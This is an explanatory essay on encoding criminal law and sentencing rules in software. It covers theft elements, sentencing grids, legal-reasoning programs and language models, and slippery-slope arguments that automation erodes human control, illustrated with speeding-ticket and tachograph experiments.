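# Encoding criminal law for automated punishment and the argument that it erodes human control

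## How criminal law can be put into a database

Criminal law defines offences and sets the punishments that courts may impose for them. Since the 1970s, researchers have written parts of the law as software, first as logical rules and more recently by giving statutes and judgments to language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such software can look up which offence fits a set of facts, recommend a sentence, or impose a penalty with no official involved. Critics argue that a series of small steps in this direction takes away people's control over what counts as a crime and how it is punished. Defenders answer that the software only helps people apply law that people have made. Who is right depends largely on what the software does, which is hard to understand without knowing how offences and sentences work.

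Encoding means writing legal rules or past decisions in a form that software can apply. It differs from codification, the older practice of collecting the law into one written statute. A code binds people because a legislature enacts it, and legislatures often don't enact the codes that are drafted. Ferguson, who helped write a draft code for Scotland, recalls in *Constructing A Criminal Code* that an Irish codifier compared the history of criminal codes to a graveyard full of drafts. A programmer can encode a single section of a statute without a vote, whether or not the country has a code, but the result has no legal force until a law or an official gives it some.

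### The parts of an offence

An offence consists of elements, the facts that the prosecution must prove to convict someone of it. Some elements concern conduct, its circumstances and its results. The fault element is the state of mind that the offence requires, such as intention or recklessness. A strict liability offence, such as speeding, has at least one element for which the prosecution need not prove fault. Even if an act fits every element, a defence may apply. Self-defence can justify the act, and insanity can excuse the person who did it.

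Criminal codes usually have a general part, which covers what all offences share, including the meaning of "intention", and a special part, which sets out the individual offences. Ferguson describes how the general part can save labour by setting a default fault element for any offence that names none. The Scottish draft makes intention the default, while the American Model Penal Code also accepts knowledge or recklessness. A programmer who puts such a code into a database writes the default rule once, so a mistake in it affects every offence that relies on it.

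Theft in England and Wales is a useful example because the *Theft Act 1968* already divides it into five elements: the thief must appropriate something, it must be property, it must belong to another person, and the thief must act dishonestly and intend to deprive that person of it permanently. The Act explains each element to some degree. For example, someone who picks wild mushrooms on another person's land steals them only if he does it for reward, sale or another commercial purpose. That rule would be easy to put into software, but dishonesty would be harder because the Act doesn't define it. The Act does list three beliefs that exclude dishonesty, which are that the taker has a legal right to the property, that the owner would consent, or that reasonable steps would not find the owner.

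The courts supplied the rest of the test for dishonesty. The UK Supreme Court restated it in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), a case brought by a professional gambler who had won £7.7 million at a London casino by reading tiny differences on the edges of the cards. He sued when the casino refused to pay. Under the restated test, the fact-finder must first establish what the person actually knew or believed, and then decide whether the conduct was honest by the standards of ordinary decent people. The court also dropped a requirement, dating from 1982, that the defendant must have realised that ordinary honest people would think him dishonest. This made theft slightly easier to prove without changing the words of the Act.

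### Setting the punishment

A statute can fix a penalty exactly, give a range, or state only a maximum. For theft the Act states only a maximum, seven years' imprisonment, so it leaves the sentence almost entirely open. The Sentencing Council writes more detailed guidelines for courts in England and Wales. Its *Theft Offences Definitive Guideline*, in force since February 2016, sorts thefts other than shop thefts into four categories of harm, based mainly on the value of the goods, and three levels of culpability. Each of the twelve combinations has a starting point and a range. The court then adjusts the sentence for aggravating and mitigating factors, including any that are not on the Council's expressly non-exhaustive lists, and reduces it for a guilty plea. The court must follow the guideline unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. Precedent, meaning earlier rulings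 that later courts follow, also guides sentences, though how strongly varies between countries.

Discretion, an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in a case, starts long before sentencing. A police officer may give a warning and take no further action. A prosecutor chooses the charge, and the same wrongdoing often fits several offences with very different sentences. *Iudicium ex Machinae* (Thomsen, 2020) makes this point, though it is otherwise a philosophical defence of automated sentencing. Magistrates or a jury decide the contested facts, and whoever passes sentence chooses one within the permitted range.

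### One bicycle, three encodings

A man finds an unlocked bicycle worth £300 leaning against a library wall after closing time and rides it home. When the police arrive, he says he thought someone had dumped it.

The oldest way to encode criminal law is to write if-then rules by hand, and *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) traces this research back nearly half a century. Under a simple rule for theft, a person is guilty if they appropriate an item, the item is property, it belongs to another, they intend to deprive the other of it permanently, and they are dishonest. The program needs facts already in those terms, so somebody has to enter "he appropriated it" rather than "he rode it home". The programmer can add the three beliefs that the Theft Act treats as not dishonest as exceptions, so that "he believed nobody could find the owner" blocks the conclusion. But a person must still decide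 from the evidence whether he really believed that. If he didn't, a person must also judge whether ordinary decent people would think him dishonest, because the program has no rule for this, and enter the answer.

In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) built a program of this kind for parts of the Italian criminal code. Their rule for snatch theft requires a theft with violence to the object but not to the victim, since violence to the victim makes it robbery. The distinction depends on how tightly the object clung to the victim's body, which nobody can measure objectively. They therefore encoded several possible levels of tightness, and the program returns a separate answer for each. If a photograph then shows a gap between the handbag and the victim's waist, the user can rule some levels out. Applied to the bicycle, the technique would return theft if the taking was dishonest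 and no theft if it wasn't. This would usefully show that the outcome depends on dishonesty, but the user would still have to decide whether the taking was dishonest.

Judgments can also contradict each other. Italy's Court of Cassation treated neck pain as an illness in 2008, but a lower court held in 2022 that it is only pain. In the encoding, this distinction decides whether the offence is personal injury. Under one legal maxim, the later ruling prevails, and under another, the higher court's does. Dovier and colleagues found no way to rank the two maxims, so the program flags a contradiction. They also tried using ChatGPT to do the encoding. When asked to encode the clinging of the object, it wrote a rule that depended on whether the thief had control of the object. One failed prompt does not show what current models can do, but Dovier and colleagues do identify manual encoding as a bottleneck.

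Software can work from a store of past cases without any statement of the rule. It needs a record of each earlier case (value, planning, previous convictions, plea, sentence) and the same details, except the sentence, for the new one. It can then search for the closest matches or fit a statistical model. In its simplest form, the model estimates how much each feature has tended to add to a sentence and sums those amounts for the man with the bicycle. Suppose a search found 200 similar thefts by first offenders, 150 of which ended in a fine. The system could show a magistrate that spread of sentences or suggest the typical fine. Real records with this much detail are scarcer than one might expect. The Sentencing Council's *Theft from a shop or stall* (2020) announced data on the factors behind magistrates' sentences for shop theft, the first release of its kind since the Council's Crown Court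 survey had ended. Because those data cover only shop theft, they would be of little help in sentencing someone for stealing a bicycle from a library wall.

A database of past sentences could not establish whether a defendant was dishonest, because it includes only people who were convicted. A database of verdicts, including acquittals, could give the probability that a court would convict the defendant. But that probability is a prediction of what a court would do, and a magistrate would still have to decide whether this defendant was dishonest.

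The two methods can be combined. Dovier and colleagues ran a learning program over groups of past judgments, most containing about 22, and from one group it derived the rule that slapping a person causes damage. The system tags rules learned this way so that the user can see when an outcome rests on earlier judgments, which in Italy are suggestions and do not become part of the legal code.

Given the Theft Act and a description of events in ordinary prose, a language model will write an answer with reasons. *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (2023) asks the model to set out its answer as a syllogism, with the statute as major premise, the facts as minor premise and the judgment as conclusion. In the paper's example, A kicks B to the ground and ends up with B's phone. Another prompting method produced "theft and assault", while the syllogism led the model to start from the article on robbery. However,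 the syllogism's minor premise described A as using coercion "to rob" B, which already included the legal label in the facts.

This matters for the bicycle because a report that the man "took advantage of an unattended bicycle" and a report that he "picked up a bicycle he thought abandoned" may both be fair descriptions. Jeong and Lee (2026) measured the effect in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*. They observe that the facts in written judgments follow the prosecution's account. They tested several systems on 3,412 South Korean cases that had ended in acquittal. One system, which earlier researchers had trained for the task partly on invented innocent cases, judged 82.93% of the defendants guilty. Jeong and Lee instead had a model judge each case in three steps (whether the act fits the offence, whether anything justified it, and whether the person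 is responsible). When the same model also argued for the defence at every step, the rate was 16.69%.

The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards, so we can't infer much from either figure about a leading model today. On a separate benchmark, adding the defence lawyer cut wrongful findings of guilt from 53.21% to 10.71% but raised wrongful acquittals from 3.93% to 33.93%. The design of the prompt therefore changed the balance between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. Where a court should strike that balance is a moral question that people have debated in criminal law for centuries.

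### From look-up to automatic decision

The same encoding can serve very different purposes, which form a rough scale.

| Use | What the software does about the bicycle | What it leaves to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up | Lists the offences that might fit | The charge, the verdict and the sentence |
| Calculation | Turns a box on the grid and a weekly income into a fine | Choosing the box, adjusting the result |
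| Recommendation | Suggests a particular fine | Accepting or rejecting it |
| Default with override | Sets the fine unless a magistrate intervenes | Finding a reason to intervene |
| Automatic decision | Convicts or fines the man | Nothing, unless he contests it |

Even a tool that only looks up offences affects the charge, because the prosecutor relies on its list. For example, the Theft Act contains a lesser offence of taking a pedal cycle without consent, which carries only a fine and doesn't require an intention to keep the cycle. If the tool missed this offence, the prosecutor could only charge theft or nothing. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) is a current example of look-up, and includes tasks that match a description of a crime to 160 statutory provisions and to 129 elements of offences.

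Software can instantly calculate a starting point from the grid in the Sentencing Council's online *Theft* guideline, once someone has assessed the offence. Stealing a £300 bicycle with little planning and little additional harm falls in the lowest box, where the starting point is a Band B fine. That is 100% of weekly income, so a man on £400 a week starts at £400. If the owner delivered food on the bicycle and lost two weeks' pay, the court may count this as significant additional harm. The starting point then becomes a Band C fine, which is 150% of income, or £600. If the court also finds some degree of planning, he starts at a high-level community order. A person made the two assessments that moved him from a fine to a community order. Courts already use calculators of this kind, and the Sentencing Council (2026) updated its drink-driving calculator this October after a change in the law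 on disqualification.

A sentence recommendation system suggests a sentence based on rules or on past sentences in similar cases. The encoding does not determine whether the software is limited to making recommendations. Dovier and colleagues advise using their program only to support a judge, but say that it could in principle decide alone.

The law can set a default and let courts override it without any software. Since 22 March 2026, courts in England and Wales have had to presume that they will suspend a prison sentence of 12 months or less (Sentencing Council, *Amendments to sentencing guidelines following the Sentencing Act 2026*, 2026). Chanter's *Suspended Sentences, Early Release And Overcrowding* (2026) lists the exceptions, including a general one for "exceptional circumstances", and noted at the end of March that no guidance yet explained the phrase. How strongly a default like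 this binds courts depends on how they interpret such exceptions.

An automatic decision is a conviction or penalty that takes effect without any official deciding the individual case. Thomsen's proposal stops short of this. The algorithm's output ordinarily determines the sentence, but a judge still tells it whether mitigating circumstances exist, and Thomsen cannot conceive of a plausible system without substantial judicial involvement. Full automation suits some areas of law better than others. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, reports that designers of such systems favour fields like tax, which involve much calculation and huge numbers of decisions. Minor traffic offences are similar, but theft is not, because it depends on whether the defendant acted dishonestly.

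All these uses apply the law to something a person has already done. Scores from tools such as COMPAS, a proprietary American product, estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. A court may use both when sentencing someone, but errors in applying the law come from wrong facts or a misreading of the law, while errors in reoffending scores come from bad forecasts.

### What human control covers

Human control here means people's power to decide what counts as a crime, how the law sets punishments in general, and what happens in each case. Parliament wrote the elements of theft, and the Supreme Court later revised the test for one of them. Parliament also sets maximum sentences and created the new presumption on short sentences, while the Sentencing Council draws up the grid. Police officers, prosecutors, magistrates, judges and juries decide what happens in individual cases.

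Software can weaken one of these powers without affecting the others. If a machine fined every person who took a bicycle, under rules that Parliament had written, MPs could still repeal the offence, but nobody would have listened to the man's story about the dump. A magistrate might be free to pass any lawful sentence while the "usual" fine on her screen came from an average that no legislature or council had chosen. It would then be much less clear that people still controlled the general level of punishment. Software can also shift control over the definition of the crime. COHUBICOL points out that a program has to follow one specific interpretation of a legal rule, so whoever writes the code decides questions that open wording had left undecided, which for theft could include what counts as dishonest.

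## The slippery slope argument and the reply that the software is only an aid

People argued about whether computers could replace judges before any program could do a judge's work. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, asked what judges know that nobody can tell a computer. He implied that there is no such knowledge, since a programmer can write down whatever a judge can state. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered him in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's own words back into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how quickly people became emotionally involved with ELIZA and how much this startled Weizenbaum.

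In a passage that Berry (2024) reproduces in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum accepted in reply that computers can make judicial decisions and may even get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He saw what computers should do as an ethical question, and argued that people should not give them work that demands wisdom, since nobody knew how to make them wise. He called the idea of a computer judge "a monstrous obscenity", according to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*.

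McCarthy wrote a hostile review, and the two men exchanged replies in April 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum denied that he had set any upper limit to a computer's intelligence. He claimed that a computer learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence will remain alien to ours in some human affairs. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy argued that people who are both deaf and blind come to see the world much as other people do, even though their experience is very different. He also asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not committing an obscenity.

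These replies were about psychotherapy, but one of Weizenbaum's objections also applies to courts. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would learn to see himself as an object, even if his symptoms went away. Similarly, a defendant might get the right sentence from a program and still conclude that nobody had thought him worth listening to.

Weizenbaum objected to computer judges. His objection alone is no reason to refuse a program that lists the offences a bicycle thief may have committed, unless such programs lead to computer judges. Someone who welcomed most of the steps gave an early account of how this might happen.

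### D'Amato's computer

In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, D'Amato (1977) imagined a computer that held every statute and reported case of a jurisdiction. He assumed that legal theorists had found a way to make the law fully determinate, and that the computer would leave no room for discretion. A lawyer would type in the facts, and a statistical model of past cases would return a number, positive if the plaintiff won and negative if the defendant won. A score near 1 meant that the law was almost entirely on the plaintiff's side, while 0.0037 meant that the case was extremely close.

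D'Amato wrote that "a start must be made somewhere" and proposed starting with preliminary disputes, such as which court should hear a case and which state's law applies. Litigants spend a great deal on these before anyone considers who is in the right. He thought criminal cases were the worst place to start because the public would resist and because American juries can acquit a defendant in defiance of the law, a safeguard that a computer bound to follow the law could not provide.

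D'Amato also kept some judges to review the computer's decisions. A higher court might review every case that scored between −0.05 and 0.05. Where a decision depended on public policy, which he considered hard to express as a fact, the computer would decide first and a court would check its decision. But he predicted that the reviewing court would adopt guidelines limiting when it could overrule the computer, and that this review might disappear altogether if the uncertainty it caused outweighed its usefulness. In his account, human review shrinks because it makes outcomes less predictable, and the system is meant to make them predictable. This is a slippery slope, though D'Amato didn't much mind it.

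Dan Hunter, the founding dean of Swinburne Law School in Melbourne, made a similar forecast in 2019. He supported AI in sentencing because he thought it could expose judges' biases. In Swinburne's *Setting a precedent in the use of artificial intelligence*, he expected such systems to only support decisions at first, but saw no reason why they wouldn't eventually move into automated sentencing. He anticipated some backlash but pointed out that people had got used to speed cameras.

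Supporters such as Hunter also expect automated sentencing, so the prediction does not come only from critics. But his forecast is weak evidence that decision support would *cause* automated sentencing. He may expect both because sentencing is expensive and produces a great deal of data. If so, refusing decision support might do little to prevent automated sentencing.

### Logical and causal slopes

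A slippery slope argument opposes a first step on the ground that it makes a bad later outcome likely or unavoidable. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1985) called the acceptable first step the instant case and the feared outcome the danger case. People connect the two in different ways. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, list four types that the philosopher Douglas Walton distinguished: sorites, precedent, causal, and a "full" type that combines the others.

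The sorites argument is named after an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, which seems to remain a heap after losing any single grain but can't remain one after losing them all. Suppose a magistrate spends ten minutes considering whether to accept a fine that the software recommends. Nine minutes and fifty seconds would surely be enough, and so would ten seconds less than that. After sixty such cuts she spends no time at all, and the fine is in effect automatic. The argument explains why nobody might object to any of these cuts, but it doesn't prove that recommendations are no better than automatic fines, because ten minutes' thought is plainly different from none even if nobody can say where the difference begins.

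An argument from precedent holds that if a machine may fine people for speeding, it would be arbitrary to insist on a magistrate for the next offence of similar gravity, and so on up to theft. The critic has to show that there is no principled place to stop, but a legislature could let machines punish only strict liability offences. Speeding would qualify because it requires no fault element, while theft would not because it requires dishonesty.

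Whether it *would* stop there is a causal question. The philosopher Bernard Williams, also writing in 1985, separated reasonable distinctions, which someone can defend with a decent argument, from effective ones, which people can hold to. *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh, makes much the same point about debates over marriage. It describes the typical slippery slope argument as a psychological claim that legislators and others in the legal system may well fail to keep the first step apart from the second, even though the two can be distinguished.

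Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, gives the fullest account of how this can happen. His standard example is gun registration leading to confiscation. One reason to expect that sequence is that a government that knows who owns the guns can collect them more cheaply. The same reasoning applies to encoded law. Once a justice ministry has paid for software that identifies offences and finds the relevant cell on the sentencing grid, it can add a function that issues the fine at little extra cost. This could matter even if nobody changes their mind about automatic fines, because some officials may have always liked the idea and objected only to the cost.

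Volokh later serialised the article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* describes a kind of slippery slope that works by changing people's minds. People tend to infer that an existing rule is probably justified, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same justification. Someone who hears that courts already use sentencing software might conclude that experts have checked it, and be more willing to let it decide alone.

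The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* describes the danger that a middle position will be too much trouble to maintain. Volokh's example is the American rule that obscenity is not protected as free speech. The Supreme Court came within one vote of abandoning that rule, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to administer. A rule that magistrates must personally consider every recommended fine for shop theft could have the same problem, because it is worth having only if they spend time on each fine, and that time is expensive.

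The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives an example from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 an official of the health commission there said that there was no "slippery slope" toward a total ban on smoking in public places, because the commission was mainly concerned about minors' access to cigarette machines. The commission later banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The example shows that official reassurances can be worthless, but not that the earlier measure caused the ban, since opinion was turning against smoking anyway.

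### What a causal argument has to show

Rizzo and Whitman stress that one step need only make the next more likely, which is much less than making it inevitable. But the increase has to be large enough to matter. Let p be the probability of the bad outcome if courts adopt the software, and q its probability if they don't. If the outcome would do harm H and the software brings benefit B, then the slippery slope is a good reason to refuse the software only if

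(p − q) × H > B.

Nobody can measure H and B precisely, but the inequality makes some common mistakes easy to see. Critics sometimes show only that automatic sentencing is likely, which estimates p without accounting for q. It is also not enough for a defender to show that the outcome is unlikely, because a small increase in the risk of a very bad outcome can outweigh a modest benefit.

Even if the inequality holds, refusal may not be the best response. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* describes the waste that results when people block a good measure only because they fear what might follow. A safeguard could lower p and keep most of B. For example, the statute that introduces a sentencing tool could forbid any sentence that a judge hasn't personally decided. A constitutional rule would be stronger because it is harder to repeal.

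*Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* raises a more general objection, that such arguments undermine themselves. It argues that they all rely on people being bad at making distinctions and sticking to them. But then people will also be bad at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, so they should give up such arguments entirely. This is a fair warning against accepting a slippery slope argument because it feels plausible. It has much less force against a critic who states each step separately and looks for evidence that it happens.

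### The seven premises

The argument that encoding criminal law erodes human control needs seven premises.

1. Encoding settles questions that the text left open. For dishonesty, a programmer can leave a blank for a person to fill in or can write a rule, such as "a person who takes an unlocked bicycle without asking is dishonest". Any such rule would be his own and not Parliament's.

2. Past sentences become the expected sentences. Once a database shows that most similar thieves were fined, a community order starts to look like something a court has to explain.

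3. Judges come to follow the advice. They remain free to depart from it but rarely do, because agreeing is quick and disagreeing takes work and may invite an appeal.

4. Legislatures drop the human decision for minor offences, and the list of those offences grows. The critic needs both halves. A machine that fines speeding drivers and never does anything else would be a small loss of control.

5. Legislatures redraft the law to suit the software. They might replace "dishonestly" with a test that a program can apply, such as whether the bicycle was registered in the taker's name. The legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman call the ideal behind such changes codified justice.

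6. People don't recover the control they have lost. A legislature can always repeal a law on paper, but by then the courts may lack the staff, skill or money to take the work back.

7. The result is wrong. This is Weizenbaum's premise, and a more recent version of it appears in Afrouzi (2024), *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. Afrouzi argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted what a good human judge would decide, since its prediction would come from correlations in legal texts.

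The first six premises are predictions, and evidence can count for or against them. The seventh is a moral judgment that someone could reject while accepting the other six. Bagaric and Wolf (2018) come close to rejecting it in *Sentencing by Computer*. They conclude that computers could set sentences more effectively and fairly than human judges, and that the shift might prompt legislatures to reform sentencing law, which they consider fundamentally broken.

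The premises also concern the loss of different kinds of control. The first is about control over the definition of crimes, the second and third over the general level of punishment, and the fourth over individual cases, so a critic who proves one of these losses still has to prove the others.

### The aid view

According to the aid view, such software only helps people apply existing law and leaves control with them. The Theft Act binds a magistrate equally whether she reads it on paper or on a screen. If Parliament dislikes how the software applies the law, it can change the law, and the programmers then have to change the software. D'Amato likewise relied on legislatures' power to reprogram the computer. He described his machine as "a glorified set of law books" that lawyers would mostly consult before trial to find out which facts they needed to prove.

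On this view, judges never had the freedom that the critics contrast with software, because written law has always limited them. Some of that law already works like a program. Bagaric and Wolf give the example of the American federal sentencing guidelines, which combine the seriousness of an offence with the offender's record. A crime at level 15 carries 18 to 24 months for a first offender and 41 to 51 months for someone with at least 13 criminal history points. A clerk with a printed table can look up these ranges as reliably as a computer can, and if they are too harsh, the people who wrote the table are at fault.

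A recommendation also doesn't have to be binding. The federal sentencing guidelines have been advisory since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005), and Bagaric and Wolf report that only 46% of federal sentences fell within the recommended range in 2014, 47% in 2015 and 49% in 2016. Judges are evidently still able to depart from the range, since they do so about half the time. But the figures don't measure how much the range influenced the sentences outside it, because a judge who goes six months below a recommendation may still have started from it.

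Defenders of the aid view can also answer the complaint that encoding freezes the law. D'Amato admitted that precedents would stop developing under his computer, but noted that people had made the same complaint about every attempt at codification. He thought legislatures were better placed than courts to reform the law, because they change it for the future, while a court that changes a rule harms someone who relied on the old one. The *Ivey* ruling on dishonesty supports his argument to some extent, because it changed the law of theft without a vote in Parliament. Judges can therefore erode human control too, if that control includes the power of elected lawmakers to define crimes.

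Software might even give people more control over sentencing by showing how courts sentence now. Hunter and two colleagues cited a study of 71,000 offences suggesting that one court in the Australian state of Victoria was three times as likely as others to imprison people for the same offence. No legislature chose that difference. A system that prompted a judge to explain why her sentence differed so much from those in similar cases would leave the decision to her and give the public a better idea of what its courts were doing.

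This reply is strong when the software looks things up or does arithmetic, but less convincing for D'Amato's own machine. He conceded that the machine would do more than a set of law books because it would reliably give definite answers. A lawyer can't argue with a score of 0.476 the way she can argue with a colleague about what a book means. When decisions are automatic, there is no judge who is free to depart from the result, so defenders of the reply have to rely on the legislature to notice and correct mistakes. The aid view therefore depends on facts as much as the slippery slope argument does, because it requires judges to use their freedom and legislatures to keep watching for mistakes.

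### How the premises combine

It is tempting to treat the argument as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose each of the first six premises has a probability of 0.8, given that the ones before it are true. The probability that all six are true is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26.

Although each step is likely, the outcome as a whole is not. This is a standard reason for distrusting slippery slope arguments, and a good one if the outcome depends on every step.

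But people may lose control even if some of these steps never happen, because there may be two separate routes. In the first, programmers settle open questions, automatic decisions spread, and lawmakers redraft the law to fit (premises 1, 4 and 5). A legislature can introduce automatic fines without waiting for judges to become deferential. In the second, past sentences become the norm and judges follow it (premises 2 and 3), which can happen without any change to the statutes. Both routes also need premise 6, since otherwise people could take back control.

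If each premise again has a probability of 0.8, the legislative route has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 and the courtroom route 0.8² = 0.64. If the two routes are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.488 × 0.36 ≈ 0.176, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.824. Multiplying by 0.8 for premise 6 gives about 0.66.

| Probability of each premise | All six in one chain | Two routes, both needing premise 6 |
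|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The argument's structure also determines how much a single refutation weakens it. If research showed that judges completely ignore sentencing advice, the probability of the single-chain version would fall to zero. In the version with two routes, the legislative route would remain, and the probability would still be about 0.41. Only premise 6 is necessary in both versions, so a defender who could show that societies reliably take control back would answer the prediction without having to dispute any other premise.

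The two-route version seems closer to how courts and legislatures work, but its figure is higher partly because its conclusion is weaker. In the chain, people lose control over the definition of crimes, the general level of punishment and individual cases. With two routes, they might lose only one or two of these. A country where judges always impose the average sentence but Parliament still writes every offence would count toward the 0.66, and some critics would find this tolerable.

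Neither number is an estimate of what will happen. The 0.8 is invented, and there is no reason to think six such different claims are equally likely. Several are also matters of degree, since judges might follow the advice in 60% of cases or in 99%. The independence of the two routes is another assumption. A shortage of money could push both legislatures toward automatic fines and judges toward agreeing quickly with the advice. If the legislative route succeeded only in places where the courtroom route did too, the figure would drop from 0.66 to 0.51.

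Above all, both calculations give only p, the probability of the outcome if courts adopt the software. If penalties had a 0.60 probability of becoming largely automatic even without the software, perhaps through more cameras and fixed fines, adopting it would add only 0.06 to that probability.

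## Whether encoding an offence changes it

Critics of encoding start from the premise that it settles questions the law's text left open. Speeding is a hard test of that premise because the offence seems to leave so little open. The driver's state of mind doesn't matter, the limit is a number, and a sensor can measure the speed. If programmers can't encode speeding without adding something of their own, they are unlikely to be able to do so with theft.

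### Fifty-two programs for one commute

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti ran this test in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They gave 52 programmers the speeds that a sensor had recorded in one car during an hour-long commute, and the speed limits for the route. Each worked alone to write a program to find the violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, and they had two weeks.

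One group had to implement the letter of the law, and another had to follow its intent. A third received a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and a spoken briefing on it.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) give the upper end as over 500 tickets for a one-hour trip. The route had at most two police cars on any day and often none.

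To see how programs can differ so much, suppose the limit is 50 mph and the sensor takes seven readings: 49, 51, 52, 50, 51, 53 and 49.

| Rule in the program | Readings that trigger it | Offences |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 is an offence | 51, 52, 51, 53 | 4 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 50 is an offence | 51 and 52 together, 51 and 53 together | 2 |
| Each reading more than 2 mph over is an offence | 53 | 1 |
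| Each reading more than 10 per cent over is an offence | None, since the threshold is 55 | 0 |

None of these programs contains an arithmetic error, and all of them apply the same limit to the same drive. The count also depends on how often the sensor takes a reading. If it had taken only every other reading, it would have recorded 49, 52, 51 and 49, and the four rules would have given two, one, zero and zero offences. An engineer who halved the sampling rate to save storage would have halved the number of offences under the first two rules, probably without thinking about the law.

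When police officers enforced speed limits by hand, nobody had much reason to ask how many offences one drive contains. An officer with a speed gun measures a driver's speed once and then pulls the driver over. The question becomes pressing only when a machine records the driver's speed for the whole journey.

Only some of these choices change the offence itself. Whether two stretches of speeding count as one offence or two depends on how the offence is defined, which one would expect a legislature or a court to decide. The tolerance concerns enforcement, because a driver slightly over the limit has broken it whether or not he gets a ticket. According to Ars Technica, most American officers allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket. A programmer who writes in a tolerance therefore turns the officer's discretion into a fixed rule.

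Leaving the tolerance out also changes the law's effect. Hartzog and colleagues argue that lawmakers wrote many laws on the assumption that officers would be lenient and enforcement would be expensive. In the experiment, the car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit, so the strictest programs would have punished a driver who was trying to comply. Practical Ethics raises the possibility that legislatures create strict liability offences partly in the hope that the police won't catch every violation. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all but one of the programmers said afterwards that they wouldn't want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. The other said she would accept it if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

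The range from no tickets to hundreds overstates how much programmers disagree, because they had different instructions. People told to follow the letter of the law should issue more tickets than people told to follow its intent. The specification reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. The experiment didn't have police officers judge the same commute, so we can't tell from it whether programmers vary more than the officers they would replace. But it does establish that the speed limit and the recorded speeds aren't enough to determine the number of tickets without a rule that somebody has to add.

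### When the law supplies the missing rule

Lawmakers can write the detailed rules that encoding an offence requires. EU law limits the hours of lorry and coach drivers, who must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel, for example. A tachograph in the vehicle records when they drive, and software compares the record with the limits. The tachograph works in whole minutes, so there has to be a rule for a minute in which the driver both drove and stopped. The EU put one in its regulations. A minute counts as whichever activity went on longest without interruption, except that any minute between two driving minutes counts as driving.

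Ana de Almeida Borges, Joost Joosten and colleagues studied these rules in *To Drive or Not to Drive* (2021). They found that one of two nearly identical driving patterns could be lawful and the other unlawful. For example, a driver in a traffic jam might move for 35 seconds, stop for 25, and repeat this for an hour, driving for 35 minutes in total. If each minute on the clock begins just as he sets off, the longest unbroken activity in every minute is driving, and the tachograph records 60 minutes of it. If each minute begins 20 seconds later, it contains 15 seconds of driving, a 25-second stop and another 20 seconds of driving. The stop is now the longest unbroken activity, so the tachograph records no driving at all.

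The EU, not a programmer, chose this rule, but the EU can hardly have wanted the timing of a clock to decide whether a driver needs a break. A lawmaker can therefore control the wording of a rule and still be surprised by what the rule does. The remedy is to test the rule on examples like this one before enacting it, which is easier with software.

### Lawyers who write code

The students at West Point had no legal training, so lawyers might agree more often. People in the "rules as code" movement have tried to find out. They want governments to issue legislation in a form computers can run, either by encoding existing statutes or by drafting the text and code together.

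*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-week experiment with three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together. In the first week, each encoded four sections of Australia's Copyright Act that allow fair use of other people's work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They had up to seven and a half hours and couldn't consult each other. They wrote their rules in defeasible deontic logic, a notation for obligations, permissions and prohibitions in which one rule can defeat another. For example, a permission to quote a novel in a review can override a general ban on copying. On average, their encoded rules were only 4.27% similar.

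At a two-hour meeting at the start of the second week, the participants agreed on the basic terms from which they would build their rules. They then worked separately again, on three sections about which works have copyright and what infringes it. The similarity rose to 57.64%, an increase Witt and colleagues attribute to a combination of manual and automated checks.

The 4.27% is less alarming than it looks because two people's rules can look different even if they would decide every case the same way, as when one calls a condition "purpose is review" and the other calls it "used for criticism". Agreeing on terms removes that kind of difference but may not remove disagreement about the law. The increase is also hard to interpret because the sections changed between the two weeks, and provisions that mostly define and list things may be easier to encode than ones that depend on what is fair.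 *ICAIL 2021*, a conference report that appears to describe the same experiment, gives an increase from 16% to 38%. Its stated limitations are the small number of participants, the lack of a standard measure of similarity, and the lack of a definitive account of what the legislature intended.

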